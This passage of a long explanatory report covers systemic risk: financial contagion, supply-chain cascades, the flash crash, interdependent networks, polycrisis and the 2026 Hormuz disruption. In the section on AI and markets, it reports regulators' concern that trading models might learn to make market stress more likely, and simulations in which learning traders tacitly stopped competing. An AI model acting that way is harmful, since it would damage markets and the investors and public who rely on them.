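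A run is still an interaction, because each investor leaves partly for fear that others will. The network models also include leverage, since $A_{ij}/E_i$ rises when banks have less capital. The crisis therefore fits Helbing's general view better than his specific point about density. Nobody has shown that a sparser network with the same leverage and overnight debts would have avoided the crisis. Acemoglu and colleagues' result implies that a denser network could have helped or done harm, depending on how the losses compared with the banks' spare resources.

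### When a supplier fails

Firms in a supply chain pass on shortages as well as losses. The economic systemic risk index (ESRI) estimates what share of total production a country would lose if a given firm stopped working. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, explain how it works:

- **Essential inputs** limit production. A firm that loses half of one essential input loses half its output, and losing half of a second one as well does no further harm. The effects of non-essential inputs are smaller and add up.
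- **Suppliers are replaceable** if other firms in their industry can take over. The model multiplies the loss a failed supplier causes by its sales divided by the output that remains in its industry, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Lost demand** travels the other way. If a customer that buys 30 per cent of a firm's output closes, the firm loses 30 per cent of its sales.

A computer repeats these steps until production hardly changes any more, and then adds up the lost output.

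Suppose a bakery buys 40 per cent of its flour from a mill with a tenth of the flour market. If the mill closes, the multiplier is 10/90, and the bakery loses about 4 per cent of its output. Suppose instead that another mill, with 80 per cent of the market, closes at the same time. The bakery never bought from that mill, but the remaining mills have only a tenth of the market between them to replace the first one. The multiplier rises to 10/10, or 1, and the bakery loses 40 per cent.

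### Dangerous pairs in Ecuador

Fialkowski and colleagues looked for such combinations in Ecuador's tax records for 2015, which cover 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. They divided the damage caused when firms fail together by the sum of the damage each causes when it fails alone. A ratio above 1 means that the joint failure does more damage than the separate failures combined.

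In the part of the network around seafood processing, the failure of the largest cargo-handling firm reduced output by 6.5 per cent, and the failure of a much smaller one reduced it by 0.2 per cent. When both failed together, output fell by 35 per cent, more than five times the sum of their separate effects. When the two largest cargo handlers failed together, output fell by only 6.7 per cent, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, so market shares alone would not have identified the more damaging pair.

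The most extreme pair in the national network works like the two mills. Both firms repair metal products, and they hold 94.3 and 2.4 per cent of the market. In the model, their separate failures cut national output by a total of 0.36 per cent, but a joint failure cuts it by 94 per cent, an amplification of 257. The small firm supplies one of 64 firms whose individual failure would cut national production by more than 80 per cent. The small firm's own failure has little effect as long as the large repair firm can take over its work.

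Such pairs are very rare. Among two million pairs chosen at random from more than 3.6 billion possible ones, only 0.14 per cent had an amplification above 4, and most of these did almost no damage to the economy. To find the serious ones, the researchers simulated the failure of up to 500 random firms at once, kept the groups that did far more damage than expected, and removed from them the firms that made little difference. They found about 30 pairs whose joint failure cut output by more than 80 per cent, although the failure of each firm alone cut it by less than 10 per cent.

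When two firms fail together, they do on average only 0.71 per cent more damage than the sum of their separate failures. Adding up the risks of single firms therefore works well for unrelated bankruptcies. The rare pairs that do much more damage together matter more if an earthquake, a war or a deliberate attack hits particular firms at the same time.

Fialkowski and colleagues contrast this with DebtRank, in which two failures together never do more damage than the sum of what each does alone. This limit does not hold for banks in general. In the example with four creditors, losses of 12 and 8 ruin nobody separately, but a combined loss of 20 ruins all four.

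### Would the whole country really stop?

The figure of 94 per cent is hard to believe as a forecast. If 64 firms could each stop most of Ecuador's production, an ordinary bankruptcy or a long strike at any of them should already have caused a national disaster. The model leaves out several ways in which firms cope:

- Firms cannot look for new suppliers in the model, which only estimates from market shares how easily they could replace one.
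- Prices do not change, so an important firm cannot outbid others for scarce supplies.
- The data are yearly totals and do not show stocks in warehouses or how fast shortages spread.
- There are no imports, and the data show a firm's industry but not its exact products.

Fialkowski and colleagues accept that the cascades might take months, which would give firms time to adapt and make the results an upper limit. They argue that some amplification should remain as long as adjustment can fail under enough strain. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Kertész and colleagues want future models to include inventories, substitution and new suppliers, and want researchers to test them against past disruptions.

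Real disruptions have so far spread on a much smaller scale. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and by more if the supplier made specialised products. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021) estimated that the 2011 earthquake and its effects through supply chains reduced Japan's economic growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

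Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 shows how much substitution can achieve even in the short run. Russia had supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas, and some industry leaders had predicted economic collapse if the supply stopped. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann (2023) found that firms and households used less gas, switched fuels and imported products that take a lot of gas to make. Output fell in the most energy-intensive industries, but the economy as a whole avoided a deep recession.

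### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs react in milliseconds, so people have no time to adapt. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Helbing cites this flash crash as an example of the unexpected behaviour that can result when computers make most trades.

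Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the sequence of events in their official report, published in September 2010. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

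High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon tried to get rid of them, but sold them largely to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program's target rose with volume, as if more trading meant more buyers. If volume doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, for example, the target would rise from 4,500 to 9,000. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

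As prices fell, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading. Some shares then had almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. Prices in the E-mini market began to recover after an automatic five-second halt in trading.

Later evidence complicates this account. The exchange, CME Group, pointed out that the program sold more than half its contracts after prices had started to rise. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so the crash did not require their programs to malfunction. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) found that traders who normally keep prices in different markets in line had stopped doing so, which left the E-mini market without buyers from elsewhere.

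In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and attributed the crash to a large sale in an already unsettled market.

The flash crash is a fairly good example of systemic instability, though not a pure one. The programs mostly worked as designed, and the harm came from their combination. But a program that sells $4.1 billion of contracts regardless of price is badly designed, and a simple price limit might have prevented much of the fall.

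### Will AI make markets less stable?

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules, but regulators now worry about programs that learn their own strategies, or that resemble each other because they learned from the same data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also lists herding by similar models as a systemic risk. Both sources describe what could happen rather than crashes that AI has already caused.

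Experiments have produced mixed results. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated traders that learn by trial and error. They came to avoid competing with each other and earned higher profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Prices then contained less information about what assets were worth.

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), at the Federal Reserve, gave language models a task that earlier researchers had used to study herding among finance professionals. The models followed the crowd less often than people did and relied more on their own information, which could make price bubbles less likely. But instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. The task was also much simpler than a real market, and it did not test what happens when many firms' models make the same mistake.

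Regulators cannot yet measure how similar the AI models used by different firms are. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. In January 2026 the UK parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests designed for AI. Such tests would have to run many firms' systems together, because a program that looks safe when tested alone may behave very differently when other programs react to it.

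## Can a crisis in one system set off a crisis in another?

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues worked out what can happen when two networks depend on each other like this. Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations shut down, parts of the communication network failed as a result, and more power stations then shut down.

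### Two networks that need each other

The model has two networks of equal size, and each node has one partner, chosen at random, in the other network. An attack removes some nodes from the first network. Two rules then apply until no more nodes fail:

1. A node fails if its partner fails.
2. A node fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected part of its own network.

Damage can therefore spread back and forth between the networks. When a node in one network fails, its partner in the other fails too. This may cut off more nodes in the second network, and their partners in the first then fail.

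Suppose that links join nodes at random and that each node has $k$ links on average. Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the attack, and $P$ the share still working at the end. A surviving node has no link to the working part of its network with probability $e^{-kP}$. To keep working, both the node and its partner need such a link, so

$$P = p\,\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2.$$

In a single network there is no partner, and the bracket is not squared. The table compares the two cases for $k = 4$.

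| Nodes that survive the attack | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 26% | 2% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when only 25 per cent of nodes survive the attack. The interdependent networks collapse when about 61 per cent survive, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 per cent to zero.

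Just past this threshold, the cascade slows before it destroys both networks. If 61 per cent of nodes survive the attack, the first network soon has 54 per cent of its nodes working. The second then has 45 per cent, the first 41 and the second 39. The losses then shrink until about 31 per cent of nodes are working, after which they grow again until none are.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that very well-connected nodes, which help a single network survive random failures, make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub with hundreds of links still fails if its partner in the other network has only one link and loses it.

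### A test with superconductors

Ivan Bonamassa and colleagues (2023) built a physical version of the model from two layers of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. The film between the layers conducted heat but not electricity. When a segment in one layer stopped superconducting, it gave off heat, which could make segments in the other layer fail too. With a large enough current, the layers changed state abruptly.

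*The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that such experiments agree very well with simulations. The paper's own simulations vary how far the heat spreads. As in the abstract models, the material is most sensitive when the heat spreads an intermediate distance, probably because it then reaches just beyond the edge of a damaged area. In the abstract models, a distant partner matters as much as a near one, but heat that spreads further is weaker at each point, so long-range coupling can protect the material as it warms up.

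Failed segments of the superconductor can also recover. When one cools, it stops heating its neighbours, which helps them recover too. The experiments confirm that mutual dependence can cause abrupt collapse and show that the details of the dependence matter. They do not show that power grids and communication networks depend on each other in the way the model assumes.

### What if the dependence is only partial?

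Many real nodes can manage without their partner for a while. Telephone exchanges have batteries, for instance, and power stations can run for some time without instructions. Suppose that only a share $q$ of nodes need a partner, and that the attack removes partners together. The equation becomes

$$P = p\,\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)\left(1 - q\,e^{-kP}\right).$$

With four links per node and half the nodes dependent, the collapse comes at 46 per cent instead of 61, and the final drop is from 11 per cent to zero. If only a quarter are dependent, the networks shrink gradually and disappear at 33 per cent. The collapse is abrupt only if more than a third of nodes are dependent. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin (2010) had already shown that weaker dependence can make an abrupt collapse gradual.

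In simulations by Di Muro and colleagues (2016), repairing failed nodes at the edge of the working part of a network could also sometimes prevent a collapse, if the repairs were fast enough.

A more serious objection is that dependence can make a system safer. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) replaced the abstract grid with a model of power flows and let operators use the communication network to limit a cascade. In all but the most extreme version, closer coupling between the power and communication networks made blackouts less severe. The abstract model gave the opposite result because its communication network can fail but can't help limit a cascade.

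### Stresses, triggers and polycrisis

Nobody has mapped which parts of the world's food system depend on which parts of its energy system, so researchers who study global crises work mostly with concepts rather than equations. Their best-known concept is polycrisis, a word Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used in the 1990s and the historian Adam Tooze later popularized. Michael Lawrence and colleagues defined it in 2024 as the "causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects".

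The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre where Lawrence works, explains crises with a model of stresses and triggers. A stress builds up over years or decades and makes a system less able to recover from shocks. A trigger, which takes seconds to weeks, then pushes the weakened system into crisis. For COVID-19, the trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread. The stresses included growing contact between people and wild animals, fast international travel and hospitals in poor condition. In stability analysis, stresses move a system closer to its tipping point, and triggers are the disturbances that push it past that point.

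*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) lists 14 stresses that affect nine global systems, such as food, energy, health and the economy. The stresses include rising temperatures, financial interconnection, economic inequality and the spread of AI. One stress can weaken several systems, so two crises may coincide because they share a cause, even if neither set off the other.

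The list comes from a survey of published risk reports and from the researchers' judgement about which systems each stress affects. It does not show how close any system is to a tipping point. The model is also hard to refute. Lawrence and colleagues write that events become triggers only because stresses have already weakened the system, and on that view any crisis confirms the model. A fair test would need to measure the system's weakness before the crisis. They suggest measuring whether the system needs more and more time and money to recover from shocks.

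Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, ask how such processes could contribute to a far larger disaster, one that kills roughly 10 per cent of humanity. They object that early research on such disasters often looked only at the hazard, such as an asteroid or a changing climate. The death toll also depends on vulnerability, for example whether countries keep trading food after bad harvests. They argue that much of the risk comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system.

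This is a useful correction, but Arnscheidt and colleagues present it as a conceptual framework rather than a complete causal model. The abrupt collapse of interdependent networks is a mathematical result with laboratory support, but the claim that real crises could combine into a global catastrophe rests on expert judgement.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel have fought with Iran since 28 February 2026 is a real example of a shock passing from one system to another. It quickly disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In 2024 the strait carried 27 per cent of traded oil, 20 per cent of liquefied natural gas and up to 30 per cent of traded fertiliser, according to IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security*.

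The disruption has varied. The fertiliser industry welcomed a reopening in June (Southeast AgNET, *TFI Responds to Strait of Hormuz Reopening*, 2026), but only two tankers passed on 24 August (Offshore Engineer, *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low*, 2026). In early December, crossings visible by transponder were at 6 per cent of their pre-war level of about 138 ships a day (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026). This figure overstates the loss of oil because some tankers cross with their transponders off, as Tan reported in September (*Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026).

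#### Energy

Between March and September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. In October, supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. These figures from the International Energy Agency appear in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Exports from the Middle East had recovered despite continued attacks on ships, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

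The market also came back into balance because people used less oil. Demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and the agency expected it to still be down 2.7 million in the fourth. Diesel was still in short supply in November, and governments were releasing emergency stocks.

#### Sulphur and phosphate

The shock spread most clearly through sulphur, which refineries and gas plants remove from oil and gas. Factories turn sulphur into sulphuric acid, which they use to make fertiliser from phosphate rock. The Gulf region usually supplies 40 to 45 per cent of the world's sulphur exports, according to *Iran war*, a June article by the International Food Policy Research Institute. Since sulphur is a by-product, a higher price does little to increase its supply.

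The price of sulphur rose from less than $100 a ton in 2024 to more than $400 at the end of 2025, before the war began, according to farmdoc daily, an American site on farm economics. The war then pushed it above $1,000 by August 2026.

The shortage affected factories far from the Gulf. Argus' *S Africa sulphur imports fall by 68pc, acid output cut* (2026) reports that South Africa imported 68 per cent less sulphur in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, and that producers there cut acid output. The OPEC Fund says the shortage also affected phosphate producers in Morocco and China. By August, producers in the Americas had cut output too, according to S&P Global's *Sulfur scramble* (2026).

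Governments made the shortage worse. China and Russia restricted exports to protect their own users, and India suspended sulphur exports in July. Argus expected the Indian suspension to have little effect because the country's exports had already slowed (*India's sulphur export halt to trim availability*, 2026). But a modelling study on the Food Security Portal found that restricting fertiliser exports can considerably amplify such a shock. Each government that restricts exports protects its own farmers but leaves less for everyone else, much like the users of a commons.

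In October, White (2026) reported in *Some relief in sulfur prices, but global supplies still constrained* that sulphur prices had eased.

#### Nitrogen fertiliser

Nitrogen fertiliser recovered much faster. The Middle East supplies about a third of the world's exports of urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser, which is made from natural gas. IFPRI reports that the price of urea roughly doubled within weeks of the closure. By mid-June the disruption had held up 3.9 million tonnes of exports. But prices had begun to fall in May, when the northern planting season ended and China announced that it would lift its ban on urea exports. Other suppliers also replaced part of the missing urea.

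IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) reported in mid-September that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate was still expensive and sulphur had become a major bottleneck. Urea cost about $409 a tonne at the end of August (Clarksen, 2026, *Fertilizer market enters autumn with urea steady, phosphate tight*).

The price fell even though Gulf supplies had not returned. At the end of October, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) still described a severe loss of exports. Other producers made up part of the difference, and some farmers may have bought less fertiliser. Buying less also helps to bring the price down, but it can mean a smaller harvest months later.

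#### Food

In April FAO warned that late fertiliser deliveries could reduce harvests, as S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026) reports. No global food shortage had developed by December. FAO estimated the year's cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 per cent less than in 2025 but slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes it expected people, animals and industry to use. Its index of world food prices was 5.4 per cent higher in November than a year before.

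The Gulf states export little grain, which is one reason this crisis has differed from the one in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of both grain and fertiliser. Poor households have still suffered. In low- and middle-income countries, consumer prices rose by about 3.6 per cent in the first months of the war, and IFPRI notes that households in low-income countries spend about half their income on food.

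The full effect on harvests may come in 2027. FAO says expensive fertiliser and fuel are already discouraging farmers from planting more wheat. In South Africa, the area planted with maize could shrink by about 10 per cent, though partly because of the weather pattern El Niño.

### Which account fits Hormuz better?

The shock spread from energy to fertiliser, but its effect on food was weaker. In the network model, a node stops working as soon as its partner does, whereas most buyers of oil or urea could pay more, find another supplier or use less. Phosphate plants behaved more like the model's nodes because they could not easily replace sulphur.

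The Cascade Institute's model also partly fits. Sulphur was already scarce before the war, and its market has taken longer to recover than the nitrogen market. But sulphur is also harder to replace, which could explain the slower recovery too, and one case is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The model fits the start of the crisis less well because it treats triggers as largely random, like the lightning that starts a forest fire, whereas governments chose to fight this war.

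### Does the word "polycrisis" add anything?

The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the idea in 2023 as "just history happening". Several crises can indeed coincide by chance. Suppose each of the Cascade Institute's nine systems has a 10 per cent chance of being in crisis in a given year, independently of the others. At least two would be in crisis in about 23 per cent of years, and at least three in 5 per cent. A long list of simultaneous crises is therefore weak evidence that they are connected.

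The economist Noah Smith made a different objection in *Against "polycrisis"* (2022). He argued that the world economy has many mechanisms that counteract shocks, and that one problem sometimes relieves another. An economic slowdown, for example, lowers the price of oil. The recovery of the urea market supports his argument.

The definition is also vague about how much harm counts as significantly degrading humanity's prospects, so people could argue indefinitely about whether the Hormuz disruption qualifies.

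Supporters reply that the world has changed. Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) think the growing scale of human activity, denser connections and less diversity make several systems more likely to fail together. Tooze argues that people could once blame their troubles on a single cause, but that this no longer seems plausible. Lawrence and colleagues add that leaders who look only at the trigger leave the underlying weakness in place. For instance, governments could reopen the Strait of Hormuz and still depend on one region for almost half of the world's sulphur exports.

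These replies justify studying the connections, but the general claim can't be tested unless researchers predict which systems a shock will reach, how badly and how soon. Work on fertiliser came fairly close. In June IFPRI identified sulphur as a major concern for phosphate producers, and by August several had cut production. IFPRI based this warning on knowledge of who exports sulphur and how factories use it, and did not need the concept of a polycrisis. However, IFPRI was too pessimistic about nitrogen. It had said that fertiliser markets would not return to normal before the end of 2026 even if the war ended at once.

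## What data would the models need, and what exists?

IFPRI could warn about phosphate producers in June 2026 because trade statistics show which countries export sulphur. These statistics do not show which factory buys from which refinery, how much sulphur it has in stock, or what it would do if deliveries stopped. A model that follows a shock from one unit to the next needs details like these. It requires five kinds of data:

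- **Links:** which units interact, such as who lends to whom.
- **Strengths:** how large each loan, delivery or flow is.
- **Responses:** how a unit behaves when its neighbours change, such as how hard a driver brakes.
- **Reserves:** how much loss a unit can absorb, such as a bank's capital or a factory's stocks.
- **Changes over time:** how all of these shift, especially in a crisis, when firms look for new partners.

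Existing records cover links and strengths best. Responses are harder to observe because people may behave in a crisis in ways that earlier records do not show.

### Why totals are not enough

Suppose four suppliers each make 100 car seats a week and four carmakers each buy 100. Then one supplier closes. The number of carmakers that fail depends on which suppliers each one buys from and how many seats it can lose without failing.

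| Who buys from whom | Each can survive losing half its seats | Each can survive losing a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Every carmaker buys 25 seats from each supplier | None fails | All four fail |
| Every carmaker buys all 100 seats from its own supplier | One fails | One fails |

Each firm's total trade is the same in both networks, as is the trade between the two industries, so someone who knew only these totals could not tell which network was safer. Spreading purchases helps only if each carmaker can absorb its share, as with losses shared between banks.

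Christian Diem and colleagues (2024) measured this error with data on about 243,000 Hungarian firms. They simulated shocks of the same size on the full network and on a version that merged the firms into industries. The merged version underestimated production losses by up to 37 per cent, largely because firms in the same industry often have very different suppliers and customers. *Company size can hide where supply-chain risks sit* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Bank of Italy study of five European countries, which found that real networks of firms have far fewer links than industry tables imply.

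### The Planetary Nervous System

FuturICT planned to feed its Planetary Nervous System with data from social media, public infrastructure, smartphones and sensor networks. *The FuturICT Knowledge Accelerator* had also listed GPS, search queries and email use. It argued that real-time measurement would reduce delays in decisions, which often make control unstable, as slow reactions do on the ring road. A later plan, *FuturICT* (2011), proposed linking the microphones, cameras and motion sensors in people's phones and paying the owners small amounts in return.

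Raw records like these do not show what people are doing. *A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2013) describes how a computer could divide a GPS track into trips and stops, then infer the purpose of each stop, such as work or shopping, from patterns in other people's activity diaries. The results would contribute to measures of well-being broader than gross domestic product (GDP).

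FuturICT also aimed to measure a "social footprint", like the ecological footprint, to show how decisions affect things like trust and cooperation. It is unclear how anyone would measure trust from phone data. The 2010 outline also proposed "moral sensors" and "compliance detectors" to identify changing norms, but a government could also use them to find dissenters.

The project promised to open its data to everyone and to let people control their own data, but it is hard to do both. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with names removed, and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The 2010 outline suggested instead publishing artificial data with the same statistical properties. That can help, but the more faithfully such data reproduce rare patterns, the more they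 may reveal about the few people who fit them.

Nobody built the system on the planned scale. Helbing's group at ETH Zurich developed a small version called Nervousnet, a phone app that let users choose which sensor readings to record and share, but it remained a research tool. In *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, Helbing (2015) presents the Planetary Nervous System as a "Citizen Web" that people would run together. He warns that more data do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because analysts may fit a model to irrelevant details or find meaningless patterns. He also argues that as people connect more systems, complexity grows faster than the volume of data and much faster than computing power.

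### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of the errors Helbing had in mind. From 2008 Google used people's searches to estimate flu cases without the delay of a week or two in official American figures. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that worked best together. If each term had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the flu curve by accident, about 50 would do so. Some terms tracked winter rather than flu, and in 2009 the system missed the first wave of swine flu, which came in spring.

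David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than the system did. The researchers suspected that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. For example, Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led healthy people to search for flu more often. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

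Lazer and colleagues still got better results by combining the searches with the older official figures than by using either alone. But a platform's records partly reflect how the platform works, and outsiders may not know when its owner has changed it. Kertész and colleagues list this dependence on the platform among the main limitations of their field, along with samples that researchers use because they are easy to get.

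### What exists now?

| Data | Coverage | Delay | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-to-firm tax records | Sales within at least 15 countries | Months to years | Tax offices and approved researchers |
| Loans between banks | Varies by country, best for large loans | A day to several months | Supervisors, central banks and a few researchers |
| Phone locations | Customers of particular networks or apps | Hours to weeks | The companies, their partners and buyers |
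| Conflict events | Most of the world | A week to a year | Largely public |
| Electricity grids | Good for total demand and output, poor for equipment settings | About an hour for totals | Totals are public, detailed models are restricted |

#### Firms

Value-added tax (VAT) records are the most complete data on trade between firms. Firms pay VAT at each stage of production, and some tax offices require them to report how much they sold to each business customer. The OECD's *How tax data unlocks new insights for industrial policy* (2025) counts at least 15 countries with such data, including Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, Estonia and Italy.

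Countries' VAT records differ in ways that affect any comparison between them. *Understanding supply chains in OECD countries from VAT transaction data* (Green, Palmou and Tsoref, 2025) describes data that start in 2002 for Belgium and 2019 for Italy, and that cover only 2008 for Spain. Croatian firms have 42 suppliers on average and Estonian firms have 8. Reporting rules may explain part of this gap, since Croatia records sales of any size, while Estonia requires firms to report only sales above €1,000 a month. The average link is worth about €10,000 a year in Croatia and €32,000 in Estonia, which is consistent with the Estonian data omitting many small links.

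Foreign trade is a larger gap, because VAT records usually do not identify the foreign supplier, and manufacturers buy 50 per cent of their inputs abroad in Croatia and 45 per cent in Estonia. Tax records also contain little about firms' reserves because they leave out stocks and spare capacity. The delay in obtaining VAT data may shrink, since tax officials at a forum described by the OECD (2026) discussed collecting it in near real time.

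Even good records are hard for other researchers to check. Fialkowski and colleagues published the code for their study of Ecuador, but they cannot legally share the tax data.

#### Banks

Supervisors hold the most useful data on loans between banks. In the European Union, banks normally report each quarter every exposure to a single client that is worth at least 10 per cent of their core capital. These reports cover the loans most likely to ruin a lender but can miss many smaller ones. Mexico's central bank collects more detailed daily data. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues (2015) used them to study four kinds of link between Mexican banks: loans, derivatives, foreign exchange and holdings of each other's securities. They found that analysing only one kind of link underestimated systemic risk by up to 90 per cent.

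The public sees almost none of this data, partly for good reasons. News that a bank has lent heavily to a troubled one could start a run. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check the model behind a supervisor's reassurances, and that a national supervisor may not see what foreign banks owe each other.

#### Phone locations

Phone networks record which mast a phone uses, and many apps record its position more precisely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google published daily changes in visits to shops, workplaces and other places in more than 130 countries, usually within a few days. It stopped updating the data in October 2022. Researchers who rely on such data can lose them when a company's priorities change.

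These data cover some groups better than others. Amanda Coston and colleagues (2021) compared commercial phone data with voting records from North Carolina and found that older and non-white voters were less likely to appear in the phone data. A health department that used the phone data to decide where to open test centres could therefore neglect the people most at risk.

Location data also make surveillance easy. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced an order to stop the data broker X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data on visits to sensitive places, such as medical clinics and places of worship. Counts of how many people travel between districts are much safer than individual tracks and are enough for many models of epidemics or traffic.

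#### Conflict events

Conflict data are the easiest to obtain. Each year, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program publishes a list of deadly events since 1989. It also publishes provisional monthly updates with a delay of about a month. ACLED updates its data weekly and includes protests and clashes in which nobody dies, but users have to register and do not all get the same access.

Both rely heavily on news reports, which are a biased record of violence. Weidmann (2016) compared news-based data from Afghanistan with military records and found that the news was more likely to report violence in places with mobile phone coverage. Using news data alone could therefore lead researchers to overestimate the effect of phones on violence. The datasets also don't record who influenced whom, so modellers have to infer contagion or retaliation from the timing and location of events.

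#### Electricity grids

Since 2015 ENTSO-E has run a public website with data on Europe's electricity. EU rules require grid operators to publish total demand, output by type of plant and flows between countries within about an hour. The output of individual large generating units follows five days later.

These data would not have been enough to foresee the Iberian blackout. Modelling that cascade requires the voltage at which each plant disconnects and the reactive power it absorbs, and many of the plants were too small to appear individually in the data. Operators have detailed models of their own grids but restrict access, partly because an attacker could use them. Researchers therefore often test their methods on artificial grids, as Albustami and Taha did.

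### A map of the world's supply networks

Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, proposed to join the national maps of trade between firms. They estimate that the world has more than 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links. Their plan starts with the European Union:

1. Each member country collects VAT records of sales between its firms.
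2. The EU joins these networks using its records of trade between members. The result would cover nearly 20 per cent of world GDP.
3. Customs data add the links to firms outside the EU, which would bring in almost 40 per cent of global trade.
4. Other trading blocs do the same, and international organisations agree on common standards.

The United States has no VAT, so researchers would have to use commercial data and surveys there. According to the proposal, rival countries will also not share such data in the foreseeable future. Stefan Thurner, a co-author, said at the time that nobody had yet linked the networks of even two countries, according to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute he heads.

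Progress since then has been slow. The OECD and the European Commission set up a group called LIFT to compare national VAT data. Its first results, from September 2025, describe Croatia and Estonia as two separate networks. Green and colleagues report that the Dutch and Canadian statistical offices have tested a secure way to link firms across borders, but only with mock data. In March 2025 the EU adopted rules that will require firms to report sales to businesses in other member states electronically from July 2030. These reports could supply the missing links for the second step of the plan, but the rules are meant to fight tax fraud and do not by themselves give researchers access.

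Commercial data offer a quicker but less complete map. In *Uncovering the complexities of global value chains* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a trial in which it combined such data. One dataset has more than 300 million records of container shipments from 2018 to 2024, covering about half of the world's container trade by volume. Another lists more than three million relationships, including those between suppliers and customers, for over 400,000 companies. It does not give the value of these relationships, and it over-represents large listed companies. The trial used past data, so it does not yet monitor events as they happen.

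Other researchers extract links from text. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) notes that in 2002 Thomas Choi and Yunsook Hong mapped by hand the suppliers behind one part, the centre console, in three car lines. Language models can now read far more documents, and *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) applies them to the semiconductor industry. But this method still misses suppliers that no document mentions.

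Even a complete list of firms and links would leave out products and locations. Brintrup (2026) argues in *A Multilayer Network Analytics Framework for Assessing Structural Vulnerability in Supply Chains* that this omission makes such networks underestimate risk. For instance, two suppliers may look independent although each has its only factory beside the same river. Brintrup's map of the COVID-19 vaccine supply chain includes products and places as well as firms.

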